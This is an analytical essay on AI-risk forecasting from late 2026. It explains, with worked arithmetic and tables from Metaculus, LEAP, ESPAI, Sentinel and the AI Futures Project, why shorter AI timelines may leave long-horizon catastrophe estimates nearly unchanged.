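| 10 October 2026 | Polymarket traders | 40% for Anthropic pausing training that month |

LEAP's 2% for 2050 comes from human experts and AIRO's 6% comes from AI models, so the difference does not show that the risk tripled over the summer. The models' forecasts also varied on the same day. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5%, below the human experts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. AIRO has no reading from before July to compare with its September one.

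AIRO's weekly forecasts should be more useful for later events, but it is unclear how much weight to give them. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill carries over to less ordinary ones. If the models' estimates jumped after a week of alarming headlines, the headlines might have caused the jump, rather than new evidence about the danger.

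Metaculus could provide a better test, because its question pages include a timeline of past forecasts. A jump in forecasts in the days after 8 September, following a quiet month, would suggest that Coxon's resignation had changed people's estimates. The July break-in should arguably have had a larger effect, since it was evidence about how AI systems behave, while Coxon mostly described opinions that others in the field had already expressed.

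Even a reasonable reaction to the July break-in might be hard to distinguish from the forecast's usual movement. If a forecaster starts at 1% and thinks such a break-in was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that wasn't, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, and the forecast rises to about 2%. The community prediction on extinction has been at 0.3%, 1% and 2% at different times since the start of 2024, without any comparable event to explain the changes.

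## Why shorter timelines may leave a risk figure unchanged

In November 2026, forecasters who follow AI closely moved their dates for superhuman AI years earlier. This change should raise some forecasts of AI catastrophe a great deal and others hardly at all, and simple arithmetic is enough to tell which.

### How far the dates moved

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and updates them often enough to show when they changed. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered that year the most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. According to FutureSearch (2026), whose own forecasters had expected a later arrival, the scenario's forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early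 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI system so capable that a company that had it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

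Less than three months later, the group's forecast dates moved much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

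Sentinel, a forecasting group, asks its forecasters when AI will be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In spring 2026 its five forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the group's median was 2031. By 19 November, when Croxton (2026) reported on the new forecasts in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, the group's date was about 2028. If the same five people answered, at least three of them must have moved their dates to about 2028 or earlier, because one or two changed forecasts could not have moved the median that far.

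Metaculus users changed their forecasts much less. Their median date for general AI was about 2031 in February 2026, compared with 2032 or 2033 for most of 2025, according to *AGI Timelines* (2026). The median had been 2060 in 2020, so at least 27 years of the 29-year shift came before 2026.

| Forecast made | Group | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | Metaculus users | General AI | 2032–33 |
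| February 2026 | Metaculus users | General AI | about 2031 |
| Spring 2026 | Sentinel | Better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2031 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, earliest of the AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project, all authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
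| November 2026 | Sentinel | As in spring | about 2028 |

The large timeline shifts of 2026 therefore came from a handful of people, and none of the long-running risk figures come from them. LEAP's experts and Metaculus users have given risk figures, but in their latest forecasts their dates were later or had moved only a little. The apparent puzzle arises partly because people quote one group's timeline next to another group's risk estimate. The main exception is ESPAI, whose respondents' combined date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 while their median risk estimate stayed at 5%.

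The November dates also depend on a condition that most risk questions leave out. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the spring Sentinel assumed no slowdown and no catastrophe. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of advanced AI by 2040 if nobody slows it down and 20% if somebody does. If she thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, her overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Alarming progress could make a slowdown more likely, and her overall chance would then rise by less than the published timelines suggest.

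### Arrival and danger multiply

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from the premise that the AI of its time was too limited to be a major source of existential risk, but that superintelligent AI might be one. If a catastrophe requires advanced AI, the risk by any date T is a product of two terms:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(advanced AI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, if advanced AI arrives by T)

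Timelines are forecasts of the first term. To see how much they matter, suppose the second term is always 6%, whenever AI arrives, and ignore any delay between arrival and catastrophe. Now let a forecaster become much more confident that advanced AI is near. The numbers here are invented:

| Horizon | Chance of arrival, before | Chance of arrival, after | Risk, before | Risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
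| 2040 | 25% | 60% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 2100 | 90% | 97% | 5.4% | 5.8% |

Her risk for 2040 more than doubles, but her risk for 2100 rises by less than half a percentage point because she already thought advanced AI almost certain this century. If the conditional risk stays constant, her estimate for 2100 can rise from 5.4% to at most 6%. LEAP's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, which leaves slightly more room for an increase. Complete certainty would multiply the risk by 1.25, raising 4% to 5%.

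A survey would struggle to detect the change from 5.4% to 5.8%. Many respondents would write 5% both times. The mean would not help much either. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 655 people answered the version of the extinction question that covers the next 100 years, and their mean was 14.4%. A rise in the same proportion would take it to about 15.5%. If answers varied as widely as they did on the general version, where the standard deviation was 23 points, the margin of error on the difference between two samples of that size would be

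1.96 × √(23²/655 + 23²/655) ≈ 2.5 points

which is more than twice the rise. ESPAI could miss the effect completely even if every respondent reasoned perfectly.

On some questions, expecting advanced AI sooner raises the chance that it arrives little or not at all. ESPAI's "extremely bad" question assumes HLMI, so the chance of arrival is already 100%. The general extinction question has no deadline, so the chance is close to 100% for anyone who expects advanced AI eventually. On Metaculus, will_aldred asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If users all moved their date for AGI from 2045 to 2030 and changed nothing else, their answer should remain at 2%. A flat figure is least surprising on questions like these, and ESPAI's longest series comes from one of them.

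The effect on a risk figure also depends on which milestone has moved. Metaculus has a separate question on when "weakly general" AI will arrive, and the median forecast in February 2026 was around 2027. A system meets the definition if it can pass a version of the Turing test, solve a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on school-leavers' mathematics and learn an old video game. Such a system need not be able to hurt anyone, so a forecaster could bring its date forward by ten years and have no reason to change their estimate of catastrophe probability. An earlier date for a superhuman AI researcher would give them more reason to change it, because that system could quickly build something more capable than itself.

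### When the danger comes after the arrival

In the 6% example, humanity faces a single risk of disaster soon after advanced AI appears. There might instead be some chance of disaster in every year that powerful AI exists. If that chance is 0.1% a year and AI arrives in 2050, the risk by 2100 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. If AI arrives in 2030, the risk builds up over 70 years to 6.8%. Earlier arrival then raises the figure for 2100 even though the yearly chance is the same.

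LEAP's experts seem to think partly this way. In their forecasts for a world of rapid progress, half the risk through 2100 comes after 2050, at least 20 years after AI has matched the best humans. Shorter timelines should therefore raise their estimates for 2100 by more than the simple example suggests.

Shorter timelines may raise a risk figure more if catastrophe follows advanced AI only after a long delay. If the delay were typically 20 years, the risk by 2100 would depend on the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2080, which has more room to rise than the chance that it arrives by 2100. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that people discussing timelines may mean the date of the first AI with a particular ability, the point when humans can no longer change the outcome, or everyone's death. Someone might bring the first date forward by years and the last by much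 less.

### Is fast AI more dangerous AI?

So far the calculations have held the danger from AI constant, whether it arrives soon or late. The usual objection is that an earlier arrival gives researchers less time to find ways of making AI do what people intend, and governments less time to write and enforce rules. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They think that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe of a system built soon, and perhaps the model itself. A leading company has less reason to stop and check its work when a competitor is only slightly behind.

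Early arrival could also make AI less dangerous. Safety researchers can learn more from real, capable systems than from speculation, and visible progress brings money and political attention to their work. If the dangers appear gradually, people have a chance to respond to small failures first. Many people in AI safety once feared a sudden jump instead, from harmless AI to AI that could kill everyone.

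In *Forecasting thread* (2022), an online discussion of this question, one participant weighed both sides. Longer timelines give more time for technical work and for training new researchers, but that time may be less useful if strong AI systems exist for only a short part of it. Delay could also let developers who care less about safety take the lead, though it probably means more warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. The participant decided that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

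The discussion led to the Metaculus question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (October 2022), which asks for the risk if AGI arrives in each of several periods. The table compares the community's figures from autumn 2025 with the participant's own.

| If AGI arrives in | Metaculus users, 2025 | One participant, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 60% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% |
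| 2040–2059 | 16% | 50% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | 45% |

Both columns fall with time, but the first falls much more steeply. The effect on an overall estimate can be found by spreading the invented arrival probabilities from the earlier example over the four periods. Before the change, let them be 5%, 20%, 40% and 25%, which add up to 90%. Afterwards let them be 30%, 30%, 25% and 12%, or 97% in all. With the Metaculus figures, the risk before the change is

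0.05 × 50% + 0.20 × 28% + 0.40 × 16% + 0.25 × 15% ≈ 18%

and after it 29%. The participant's figures give 45% and 52%. The same shift in timelines thus raises the total by 60% in the first case, 16% in the second, and only 8% if the danger is constant. Someone who shares the Metaculus users' view of early AGI and whose timelines have shortened a lot should have become much more worried, even about 2100.

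I would not rely much on the Metaculus column, though: its figures are far too high to fit the site's other forecasts.

If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the risk is at least 15% whenever it comes, the overall risk is at least 13.5%. Metaculus users put extinction by 2100 at 1% and extinction within five years of AGI at 2%. "Existential risk" can include outcomes that leave people alive, and some disasters might take longer than five years, but these are unlikely to account for the whole difference. It is more likely that different people answered. The question also closes in 2125, so the accuracy of the answers won't be known soon.

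LEAP gives better evidence that the risk given arrival of advanced AI depends on speed, because the same experts considered both cases. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If this difference came only from the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100, that chance would have to be five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one, which doesn't fit with a median of 80% for AGI this century. If the chance of arrival were 70% in the slow world and 100% in the rapid one, the risk given arrival would be 2.9% and 10%, so a constant 6% does not describe these experts' views.

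### Other reasons a figure might stay flat

The arithmetic explains why a risk figure for 2100, or one that assumes advanced AI, could barely change. Several other explanations are possible, and each would produce a different pattern in the answers.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Arrival by 2100 already seemed likely | Forecasts for 2040 rise sharply, forecasts for 2100 hardly move |
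| People answer in round numbers | The median stays put while the mean and the share answering 10% or more rise |
| Different people answered | The group's figure stays put while people who answered both times raise theirs |
| Forecasters did not update | The same people repeat their old answers for near and distant dates alike |
| Good and bad news cancelled out | Some people go up and others down, or people give reasons on both sides for not moving |

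Only the round-number explanation has been reasonably tested. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 waves, rounding hid a fall in the answers to the "extremely bad" question, so it cannot explain why worry did not rise. The test also ends in October 2023, so it does not cover the faster progress since then.

Researchers need answers from the same people at two different times to tell whether a change in the sample is hiding a rise in risk estimates. LEAP does not yet have these for catastrophe. Metaculus could compare the forecasts of people who answered its extinction questions in both 2024 and 2026, since its users revise their forecasts under the same accounts.

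There is good evidence that forecasters have been slow to update about AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Mowshowitz suspects that many people who changed their timelines in November were correcting an earlier failure to update, since AI companies had already described how fast their work was going. He agrees that the dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

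Forecasters can be slow to notice AI progress without being slow to notice danger. FRI's work on biological risks comes closest to testing whether they update on danger. Their forecast for a human-caused epidemic stayed at 0.3% after AI reached a capability that they had expected to raise it fivefold. They may have failed to update, or they may have been confident that safeguards would offset the added risk.

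Written explanations are the best way to separate those two possibilities. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, three of the concerned participants explained that they had lowered their estimates because of the political and public response to AI. LEAP's members also explain their forecasts, so FRI could count how often they mention new safeguards alongside faster progress. A forecaster who has not reconsidered would probably mention neither.

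Shorter timelines could quite plausibly leave a forecast for 2100 unchanged, because a small fall in the conditional risk would offset them. In the invented example, shorter timelines raised the risk by 2100 from 5.4% to 5.8%. A fall in the conditional risk from 6% to just under 5.6% would return the forecast to 5.4%, and a promising safety result or a new law could easily cause a fall that small. Keeping the 2040 forecast at 1.5% would require the conditional risk to fall from 6% to 2.5%. People whose timelines had shortened this much but who still gave the same risk for 2040 would either have become far more optimistic about what AI will do once it arrives or not have reconsidered the question.
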